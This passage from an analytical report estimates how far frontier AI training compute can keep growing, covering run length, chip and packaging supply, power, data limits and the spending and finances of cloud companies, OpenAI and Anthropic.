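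In the leading clusters, the number of chips and the 16-bit speed of each chip have each grown about 1.6× a year. Multiplying these by the 1.5× a year from longer runs gives 3.8× a year, which leaves a factor of 1.25 a year to explain. Lower-precision arithmetic probably accounts for part of it. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles a chip's speed once, which is equivalent to 1.15× a year over five years. The rest may come from better use of the chips, or from a mismatch between estimates that cover different models and clusters.

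| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4.8× | 530× |
| Everything except run length | 3.2× | 105× |
| Only the number and speed of chips | 2.6× | 43× |
| Only the speed of chips | 1.6× | 7× |

Losing a factor of 1.5 a year makes the largest run five times smaller after four years than it would otherwise be. Lower precision is also running out as a source of growth. Major developers already use 8-bit formats widely in training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so most have probably already had the doubling they offer. Nvidia's newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which would allow one more doubling if training works well at that precision.

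### The longest worthwhile run

A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and train with better chips and algorithms. Suppose these improvements make a day of training *g* times as productive each year, and the developer can't change chips or methods after starting. A run of *L* years that ends on the chosen date then delivers an amount proportional to

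*L* × *g*^(−*L*)

The first term rises with the length of the run, and the second falls because a longer run has to start with older technology. The product is largest when *L* = 1 ÷ ln *g*. The table assumes that each year chips deliver 1.4× as many operations per dollar, better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds, and the developer's budget doubles.

| What improves while the developer waits | *g* | Best run length |
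|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.4 | 36 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.2 | 8 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 8.4 | 6 months |

In the second case, an 18-month run would be worth about a third less than a 9-month run that finished on the same day. Epoch AI reports a similar result from an earlier analysis, in which the limit on run length was six months under the most aggressive scenario. Competition also favours short runs, because a developer halfway through a two-year run has nothing new to sell.

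The limit is less strict than the formula implies, because developers can add chips during a run or continue training an older model with a newer method. But even a generous limit leaves little room for longer runs. Many runs already last more than 100 days, so extending them to nine months would multiply compute by at most 2.7. At the historical rate of 1.4–1.5× a year, runs would reach that length in less than three years. Epoch AI extrapolates that runs will reach one year around 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2036.

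Once runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only as fast as the clusters' computing power. Epoch AI found that the power used for the largest runs had grown about 2.4× a year, almost the same rate as the world's stock of Nvidia chips, which had grown 2.3× a year.

### The world's supply of AI chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their revenue. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI splits the quarterly AI computing revenue of Nvidia, the largest seller, among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, for $100 billion, which works out to $25,000 each.

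Huang's figures also provide a check on Epoch AI's estimates. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's method gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. For Google's chips, Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, the company that oversees their production, and divides by a chip price based on manufacturing costs. Epoch AI is least confident about its estimates for Amazon's chips. Most of its 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

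Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing 8-bit speeds. It counts chips when their makers deliver them, which may be months before they start running, and doesn't subtract retired chips.

These data have produced two well-known growth rates. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, and a summary, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90% range of 2.7× to 4.1×. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024.

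The two rates differ mainly because they cover different periods. The first seems to describe the whole stock of chips and the second only new ones, but Emberson also fitted the trend to quarterly sales. Only the first rate includes 2023, when ChatGPT had just created a rush for H100s and sales grew about 6×. 2.5× is the better starting point for a forecast.

Growth in sales may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia hadn't recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026, as Epoch AI notes. Supply from other companies can also jump. Broadcom doubled the computing power of its shipments for Google in a single quarter of 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

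When growth in chip sales slows, growth in the total stock of chips takes time to slow too. Each year, the stock is multiplied by 1 plus the ratio of new chips to existing ones. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so companies added twice as much capacity that year as they already had. The table extends these figures in two ways, in millions of H100-equivalents.

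| Year | Added, growing 2.5× a year | Stock | Growth of stock | Added, growing 1.5× a year after 2026 | Stock | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0× | 13 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7× | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6× | 50 | 103 | 1.9× |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5× | 75 | 178 | 1.7× |

To triple the stock again in 2026, chipmakers would have to add 40 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as they added in 2025. If they add 33 million, the stock grows 2.7×, and its annual growth approaches 2.5× in later years. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6× over a year, close to the table's figure for 2026.

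If sales stopped growing after 2026, the stock would still grow 1.6× in 2027 and 1.4× in 2028. Retirements would matter more by then, because replacing worn-out chips takes a larger share of production when production is flat. Epoch AI estimates that chips last three to six years.

### A forecast of the limits in 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run feasible by the end of the decade. For power and chips, it projected the total supply and assumed that one developer could use 10–40% of it for a single run lasting two to nine months. It then converted that share into FLOP using trends in chip speed and efficiency. It separately estimated how much training data would exist and how much communication delays would limit a run. It gave each input a range of values and ran a simulation to produce a range for the result.

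| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 | Largest sites at or near 1 GW, the bottom of the range expected for 2030 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 | Supply growing in the upper half of the assumed range |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | Largest disclosed datasets far smaller than the web |
| Communication delay | 3e30 to 1e32 | Largest known run about 3,000 times smaller |

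The study concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible, which matched the existing trend. The largest runs in 2024 had used about 5e25 FLOP, and six years of growth at 4× a year multiplies that by 4,096, to about 2e29.

So far, the largest run is on that path. Two years of growth at 4× a year gives 8e26 FLOP, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4e26. Growth has been uneven, though. Grok 3 was far ahead of the path in early 2025, and the largest run has only doubled since then. To reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about 3.5× a year from now. At 2.5× a year, it would reach 5e28, a quarter of the study's figure.

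The study showed what was feasible, and developers may choose to do less. It also assumed that a developer could use 80% of its computing power for one training run. OpenAI used only about half of its compute for all its research in 2025, so a run on that scale would have taken compute from both experiments and customers. Pressure from customers is also growing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10× a year, while the capacity to generate them grows 3.4×.

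### Packaging, memory and wafers

The 2024 study projected that AI chip production would grow 30–100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so total computing power would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. The observed rate of 2.5× is in the upper half of that range. The study estimated that a 2e29 FLOP training run would require a world stock of about 100 million H100-equivalents, assuming one developer could get a fifth of them. At current growth, the world's stock will pass that level in 2027.

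Whether this growth can continue depends largely on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Google and Apple. In June 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said demand had "outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

One constraint is packaging. An AI chip consists of one or more processors and several stacks of memory, which TSMC joins together in a process called CoWoS. In late 2023, TSMC could package 14,000–15,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the silicon disc that holds many chips). The 2024 study reported a plan for 33,000–35,000 by the end of 2024 and growth of 60% a year after that, which would have led to about 87,000 by the end of 2026. TSMC has done much better, with an estimated 130,000, according to Taiwanese trade press reports cited in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

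Chip packaging is still in short supply. In July, TSMC called its capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and that the market expects TSMC to package at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. TSMC may also raise its packaging prices by 20%, according to Tom's Hardware (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

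TSMC's target for 2028 is 260,000 wafers a month, according to AsiaAI.FYI. If TSMC reaches it at the end of that year, packaging capacity will have grown about 41% a year from 2026, compared with roughly 95% a year in the two years before. With chips 44% faster each year, computing power would then grow about 2× a year instead of 2.5×. Even this may be optimistic, because chips have become faster partly by getting larger (each Blackwell chip contains two processors), so fewer fit on a wafer. But Nvidia and the cloud companies can also buy packaging from TSMC's competitors, such as Amkor and Intel.

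High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory in those stacks. When Epoch AI wrote its study, makers had already sold nearly all of their output through to 2026, and one analyst firm expected production to grow 45% a year. Actual growth must have been much faster, because newer AI chips haven't needed less memory relative to their speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. Nvidia's GB200 has about 186 and is roughly two and a half times as fast, and the later GB300 has about 288. Much of the extra HBM in 2024 came from production lines that had made ordinary memory, and factories can convert each line only once.

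The 2024 study found that the wafers themselves were less of a constraint. It estimated that 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for the relevant generation of chips, so AI could grow by using wafers that would otherwise go to phones and laptops. As with post-training, this growth has to slow once AI's share is large. The study projected that leading-edge wafer production would grow 5–20% a year. If AI's use of wafers grows 70% a year and total production grows 15%, AI's share rises from 5% in 2024 to 11% in 2026 and more than 50% in 2030.

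Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's two most advanced kinds of wafer, 3nm and 2nm, were already in short supply in September 2026. Expanding packaging won't help much if TSMC doesn't have enough wafers to package. New fabrication plants require a lot of capital and specialised labour, and TSMC's past spending growth of 15% a year increased its wafer capacity by only 8% a year. Epoch AI estimated that even if spending grew by 50% a year, capacity would grow by only 27% a year.

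### Power and the grid

An H100 needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so Meta's cluster of 16,000 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 MW. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama's, but Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

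In *Scaling Intelligence*, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found that the power needed for the largest training runs had grown 2.2× a year. They expect it to grow 2.2× to 2.9× a year in future, partly because run length can no longer grow as fast. Doing the same training in half the time takes twice as many chips and twice as much power. They forecast that the largest run in 2030 will need 4–16 GW, but didn't examine whether anyone could supply that much.

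The 2024 study did examine supply, using forecasts from utilities. It projected that US data centers would grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI and 30 GW to AI. One developer could put about 8 GW of the AI share into a single run, though estimates for that run ranged from 2 to 45 GW.

AI's power use seems to be ahead of that forecast. Growth in North America from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030 would mean about 8 GW by mid-2026. By then AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, as Bogaart and colleagues report, so the US alone was probably using more than 10 GW. These estimates may count cooling and other overheads differently, but that is unlikely to reverse the result.

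Individual sites have grown even faster. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from about 80,000 H100-equivalents to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch's list of planned sites included one with 1.1 million by July 2026 and Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million at the start of 2028. OpenAI used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. At that rate, a site with a million would need about 1.1 gigawatts.

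A million H100-equivalents running for nine months at 40% of their 16-bit peak would deliver 9e27 FLOP. The 2024 study projected that a single site could support between 1e28 and 3e29 FLOP by 2030, so the largest sites are close to the bottom of that range four years early. But the planned increase from 1.1 million to 3.7 million H100-equivalents over 18 months is growth of about 2.2× a year, down from the recent 3.3×.

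Money is rarely the obstacle to building power plants. A gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt without carbon capture and $2,500 with it, while H100s cost about $17,000 for each kilowatt they use. Epoch AI estimated that even if a developer had to pay for all its own power plants and fuel, this would have added only about 20% to the cost of its chips in 2024, rising to 40% by 2030.

A developer with enough money to buy power may still wait years to connect it. In 2024, new power plants in the US waited about five years on average to connect to the grid. New transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers up to two. Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, since gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. Gas plants may also need new pipelines, however. Developers can also buy power from an existing plant next door, but utilities may object.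 When Amazon sought 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities argued that Amazon would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

The US added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year. That is several times the study's estimate of what one run would need, although data centers today have to compete with other users for connections and equipment.

### Training across several sites

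A developer that can't get enough power in one place can split a run across several sites. Each site works on part of a batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then combine their results and update the weights, so they have to exchange data only once per batch. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra this way, and Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Google used multiple clusters for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

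The distance between data centers isn't much of an obstacle to larger training runs. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre linking data centers across the US, and each update needs two trips around the loop. That allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, the sites could process 1e16 tokens, enough for a run of about 6e31 FLOP.

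The amount of data is a bigger problem, because the sites have to exchange a correction for every weight. With 16 trillion weights at 8 bits each, one exchange over a single network switch would take about five seconds, which would limit a 300-day run to about 3e28 FLOP. But companies can install many switches and extra fibre for a small fraction of what the chips cost. Epoch AI expected enough capacity by 2030 for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

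RL is easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because a site that only generates attempts needs the latest weights and sends back text, which is tiny by comparison. As post-training takes a larger share of training compute, having one enormous site should therefore matter less.

Splitting a training run across several sites eases shortages of land, power and grid connections in any one place, which is why the study's power range extends from 3e29 for a single site to 2e30 for several. Splitting the run doesn't produce more chips or reduce the total power it needs.

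### Data and communication delay

The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text. Under a common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, that would be enough to train a 25-trillion-parameter model with about 8e28 FLOP, less than half of 2e29. Adding images and video raised the estimate to the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. This range is the widest in the study because nobody knows how much a language model learns from a second of video.

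DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a fifteenth of the study's estimate for the web, so text hasn't run out yet. But not all text is worth using, and one project discarded about 85% of the web text it filtered. Some developers also seem to use more than 20 tokens per parameter. At 60 tokens per parameter, the whole web would be enough for a training run of only 2.5e28 FLOP.

RL makes this limit less important, because the model generates its own training text. If half the compute in a 2e29 FLOP run goes to RL, pre-training needs about 580 trillion tokens instead of 820 trillion. Developers can also have models write text for pre-training. Epoch AI estimated that this might double a run's compute, since generating the data would take about as much compute as training on it. It also noted that too much model-written text could make models worse.

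Communication delay is the last limit that pre-training would reach. A model processes each batch layer by layer, and in a very large cluster the chips need at least 400 microseconds per layer to exchange results and start calculations. A model with 1,000 layers would then need at least 0.4 seconds per batch. In nine months, it could process at most 59 million batches of 60 million tokens, or 3.5 quadrillion tokens. This corresponds to about 4e30 FLOP, twenty times as much as a 2e29 FLOP run. The calculation doesn't apply to RL, where delay can become a problem much sooner.

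### Which limit comes first

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that power would probably limit training first, followed by chips. But power might be easier to expand, it said, because the energy industry has many suppliers and could grow within three to five years. Reports from the chip industry in 2026 suggest that chips will limit training before power does. AsiaAI.FYI expects chip packaging to remain a significant bottleneck through at least 2028, and TSMC's comments support this, though neither compares packaging with power.

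The shortages of packaging and advanced wafers suggest that chip manufacturing was the tighter limit on total compute in late 2026, while power mainly determined where companies could put the chips. If power had been the tighter limit worldwide, delivered chips should have been waiting for data centers, and buyers should have been in less of a hurry to order more. The limited evidence suggests that chips were not waiting long. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. That is just one company, and others may have had to wait much longer for power.

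Neither limit yet determines the size of the largest run. If the world had about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, a tenth of them could deliver about 1.6e28 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak. That is 17 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A leading developer could therefore make its final runs grow faster than the world's stock of chips for several more years, but only by taking chips from its experiments and customers. Total research compute has less room to grow this way, because it already takes up a large part of a developer's compute.

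## How far money allows training to grow

Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a few more years by paying for a larger share of it. After that, they could keep growing at the same rate only if the whole AI industry multiplied its spending every year, and the sums would soon become too large for the world economy.

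### OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the 1.9 GW of data-center power it had disclosed, and that Anthropic had at least a million. Anthropic had 1.4 GW, according to an internal OpenAI memo. Perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, after allowing for chips that buyers hadn't yet installed. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic exclude chips that cloud companies use to run the two developers' models for their own customers, which might add a quarter to each developer's total.

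Both companies were growing faster than the industry. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, and since newer chips do more with each watt, its computing power grew about 4× a year, compared with 3× for the world's stock in 2025. A developer that grows 4× while the world grows 3× multiplies its share by 4/3 each year, so the share doubles in

log 2 ÷ log (4/3) = 2.4 years

The table starts from a combined share of 20% at the end of 2025. The middle column is Josh You's example, which he calls naive. The last column assumes 2.5× growth in the world's stock, the rate that recent chip sales suggest for later years.

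| End of year | Share if the stock grows 3× a year | Share if the stock grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 32% |
| 2027 | 36% | 51% |
| 2028 | 47% | 82% |
| 2029 | 63% | Over 100% |
| 2030 | 84% | |

In practice, the two companies would have to slow down well before they reached 100%. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI chips and use many of them to rank posts and advertisements. Other customers have long contracts for theirs. Competitors are also expanding. If the five largest developers held 45% of the world's chips and each increased its holdings 4× a year while the world total grew 3×, they would have every chip in less than three years.

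Josh You acknowledges that two years of data from one company are weak evidence for a trend. OpenAI's plans already imply slower growth. The company expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power use will grow 2.5× a year and its computing power perhaps 3.3×. Training would then run out of room to grow later, but only because OpenAI's growth had already slowed.

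### What fourfold growth would then cost

Once the leading developers can't take a larger share, their compute can grow 4× a year only if the industry's does. How much more the industry would have to spend depends on how fast chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that they have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so

yearly growth in spending = 4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1

Capital expenditure, or capex, here means spending on AI chips, data centers and their power supply. Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP and almost 1% of world output. As an illustration, the table starts from $1 trillion in 2027 and compares spending in later years with an economy that stays the same size.

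| Year | AI capex | Relative to US GDP | Relative to world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | 3% | 1% |
| 2028 | $3.1 trillion | 9% | 3% |
| 2029 | $9.5 trillion | 28% | 9% |
| 2030 | $29 trillion | 87% | 29% |

Nobody could spend the sums in the last two rows, so the table is not a forecast. Ordinary economic growth of a few per cent a year would hardly change them. Josh You concludes that such growth in training would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

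The estimate that computing power per dollar improves 30% a year may be too low for recent years. In 2025, the largest cloud companies increased capex by about 70%, while the amount of new computing power grew 2.7×, so each dollar seems to have bought 1.6 times as much as the year before. If that continued, capex would have to grow only 2.5× a year, but it would still reach $16 trillion in 2030, about half of US GDP. Even the recent 70% growth can't last long, because it would bring capex to $4.9 trillion in 2030, or 15% of US GDP.

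The table also assumes that the industry's stock of chips is already growing 4× a year when the developers run out of room. If the stock had been growing only 2.5× a year, moving to 4× would require five times as many new chips as the year before, because growing from 1 to 2.5 takes 1.5 units of new chips and growing from 2.5 to 10 takes 7.5. With chips 30% more cost-effective, capex would have to rise 3.8× in that one year.

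Slower growth in spending wouldn't stop AI development, since the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if capex stayed flat.

### Who is paying

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion.

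The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they forecast in January. Amazon has said it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars that year. That would be growth of about 37%, half the recent rate and far below the tripling in the illustration.

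The four companies have little spare cash to fund even that. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for capex, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Raising capex from $730 billion to $1 trillion would take another $270 billion, so most of the increase would have to come from higher profits, borrowing or new shares.

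Shareholders have reacted unevenly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after reporting its results. Amazon's shares fell about 7%, while Microsoft's rose about 4%. Alphabet's fall is weak evidence that investors object to AI spending, because they were also worried about slower growth in its search business.

The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). If chipmakers and data-center operators are included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. The hyperscalers' debts and other commitments, many of which don't appear on their balance sheets, exceed $4 trillion.

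The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Money can move in a circle when a cloud company invests in a developer that then rents its chips, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic. A fall in one company's revenue can then hurt its suppliers, lenders and shareholders at once. The week before the report, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices later partly recovered.

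The Bank also thinks that AI investment may be raising real interest rates around the world. Rising rates would probably limit growth gradually, rather than through lenders refusing all at once. Each further data center would cost more to finance, until even the cheapest unbuilt one was no longer worth building.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two leading developers rent most of their compute, so the hyperscalers' investment pays off only if these customers can keep paying. The two developers' finances differ a great deal.

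OpenAI's revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, 2.6 times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026), which excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09, but if losses continue at this rate, OpenAI will still need more than $40 billion a year from investors or lenders.

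Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on compute it had to rent at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the quarter, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

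Anthropic's net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year has little to do with its ability to pay for chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the company had issued notes convertible into shares and had to record their rise in value as a loss. Its business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70–78 each, which would raise another $56–63 billion before fees.

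Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is much more than any of these sums. If it paid this over five years, roughly the length of its chip leases, it would spend $179 billion a year before salaries, or 2.6 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave whenever they like.

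Other companies rely on those commitments. Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321 billion of leases that hadn't yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The data centers' owners can borrow to build them because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. If Anthropic's revenue fell short, the owners and their lenders would bear much of the loss.

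### The case that the money will keep coming

Revenue has been growing even faster than compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, but this doesn't change the result. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter. If that rate continued, its revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year, while spending would need to grow threefold for compute to grow fourfold.

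Customers also seem to want more compute than suppliers can provide. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Microsoft cut its planned capex for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, not because it expected fewer customers.

The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, even though the rent for a given chip should normally fall as better ones arrive. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use one of xAI's data centers and part of another, almost as much as OpenAI had spent on all its compute in 2025. These prices suggest that AI companies need the extra compute.

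Suppliers' caution is one reason for the shortage. Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that a chip factory without enough customers can bankrupt its owner. TSMC therefore doesn't build everything that AI companies say they will need, and makers of gas turbines, whose market had been flat for a decade, are just as wary. Because these suppliers build less than their customers ask for, they are less likely to end up with useless capacity.

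But high prices for chip time also limit growth. If the price rises 30%, a developer that spends four times as much gets only 3.1 times as much compute. Developers are also charging less for their models. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If chips get more expensive while competition pushes down the price of tokens, strong demand may not produce enough profit to pay for the next round of chips.

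Like capex, revenue can't grow rapidly for many years without becoming a large share of the economy. At the third quarter's rate, OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined revenue of $108 billion a year. If this tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion after about two years and approach $9 trillion after four, more than a quarter of US GDP. Revenue could plausibly pay for one or two more years of very fast growth, but four would require AI to do a large part of the economy's work.

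### Serving users or training models

More customers bring in money, but they also use chips that could otherwise train models. Developers therefore have to pay for research and serving capacity at the same time. *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that a coordinated slowdown could give them some financial relief, though there is no public evidence that cost motivated the recent calls for one.

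The compute needed to serve AI models grows with both the number of users and how much each one uses them. If ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, Heim says, developers need close to 100 times as much compute. Most internet services can charge heavy and light users the same monthly fee because an extra user costs little. With AI, someone who uses a model ten times as much costs the developer about ten times as much.

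Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about 10× a year and capacity only 3.4×, using a separate method for each. For capacity, it imagined that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, were running Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot. It calculated how long the chips would take to process a prompt and generate an answer, then adjusted the result to match 111 measured runs. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with the 128,000-token prompts that programming agents often need.

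Nobody publishes total demand at a fixed price and model size, so Epoch AI looked at how many tokens companies process. Google's total and an outside estimate for all providers together had each grown about tenfold in a year. The outside estimate was 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second.

These totals don't show that chips were already scarce. The estimate for all providers probably includes the tokens in users' prompts, as Google's very likely does. If each 8,000-token prompt gets a 1,000-token answer, the providers were generating about 560 million tokens a second, one thirty-sixth of the capacity Epoch AI calculated. With demand growing 10× a year and capacity 3.4×, demand would take more than three years to catch up with capacity.

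Epoch AI's evidence for an earlier shortage is mainly about programmers' use of AI. If every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. With the longest prompts, the chips could supply only 500 million tokens a second. But this assumes that programmers elsewhere will use AI as much as some of the heaviest users in the world, whose employers pay for all their use.

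The growth rates aren't directly comparable either, as Epoch AI recognises. If most of the extra tokens come from small models, serving them takes much less than ten times the compute. Falling prices probably encouraged some of the growth in use, and better methods let a small model do work that once needed a large one. On the other hand, the capacity estimate assumes that the chips only serve users, when developers also need them for research. The tenfold figure is good evidence that people are using AI much more, but we can't reliably infer from it how fast the compute for serving has to grow.

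Even a small gap between growth in customer demand and growth in a developer's total compute can shrink the share left for research. In a hypothetical case, a developer starts with 100 units of compute, split evenly between research and serving. Its total compute grows 4× a year, while the compute its customers need grows 5×.

| Year | Total | Serving | Left for research | Growth of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
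| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | |
| 1 | 400 | 250 | 150 | 3× |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,250 | 350 | 2.3× |
| 3 | 6,400 | 6,250 | 150 | 0.4× |

A developer would raise prices, limit usage, or give users a smaller model long before it reached the last row. Anthropic tightened its usage limits in March 2026, and subscribers began to reach them much sooner at busy times. Heim thinks developers prefer such limits to higher prices because everyone can still use the product.

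Developers can also make each answer cheaper. Meta told investors that its Muse model is "very compute-intensive to run" but that the company expects to improve the model's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. People use AI mostly while they are awake, so a developer could use some of the chips that serve them for research at night, including generating attempts for RL.

Research still accounts for most of Anthropic's compute spending, despite demand from customers. Over a longer period, serving and training support each other, since paying customers finance the next model. They compete most when demand rises faster than a developer can add chips, as it did in 2026.

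### A slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov made a more specific forecast in May 2025 in *Slowdown After 2028*. The post looks at the cost of a single training system, meaning all the chips one developer can use for a run, along with their buildings and power. The system behind GPT-4 had about 24,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in 2022. By 2024, the largest systems had 100,000 H100s and cost $4–5 billion. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, costing $22–28 billion.

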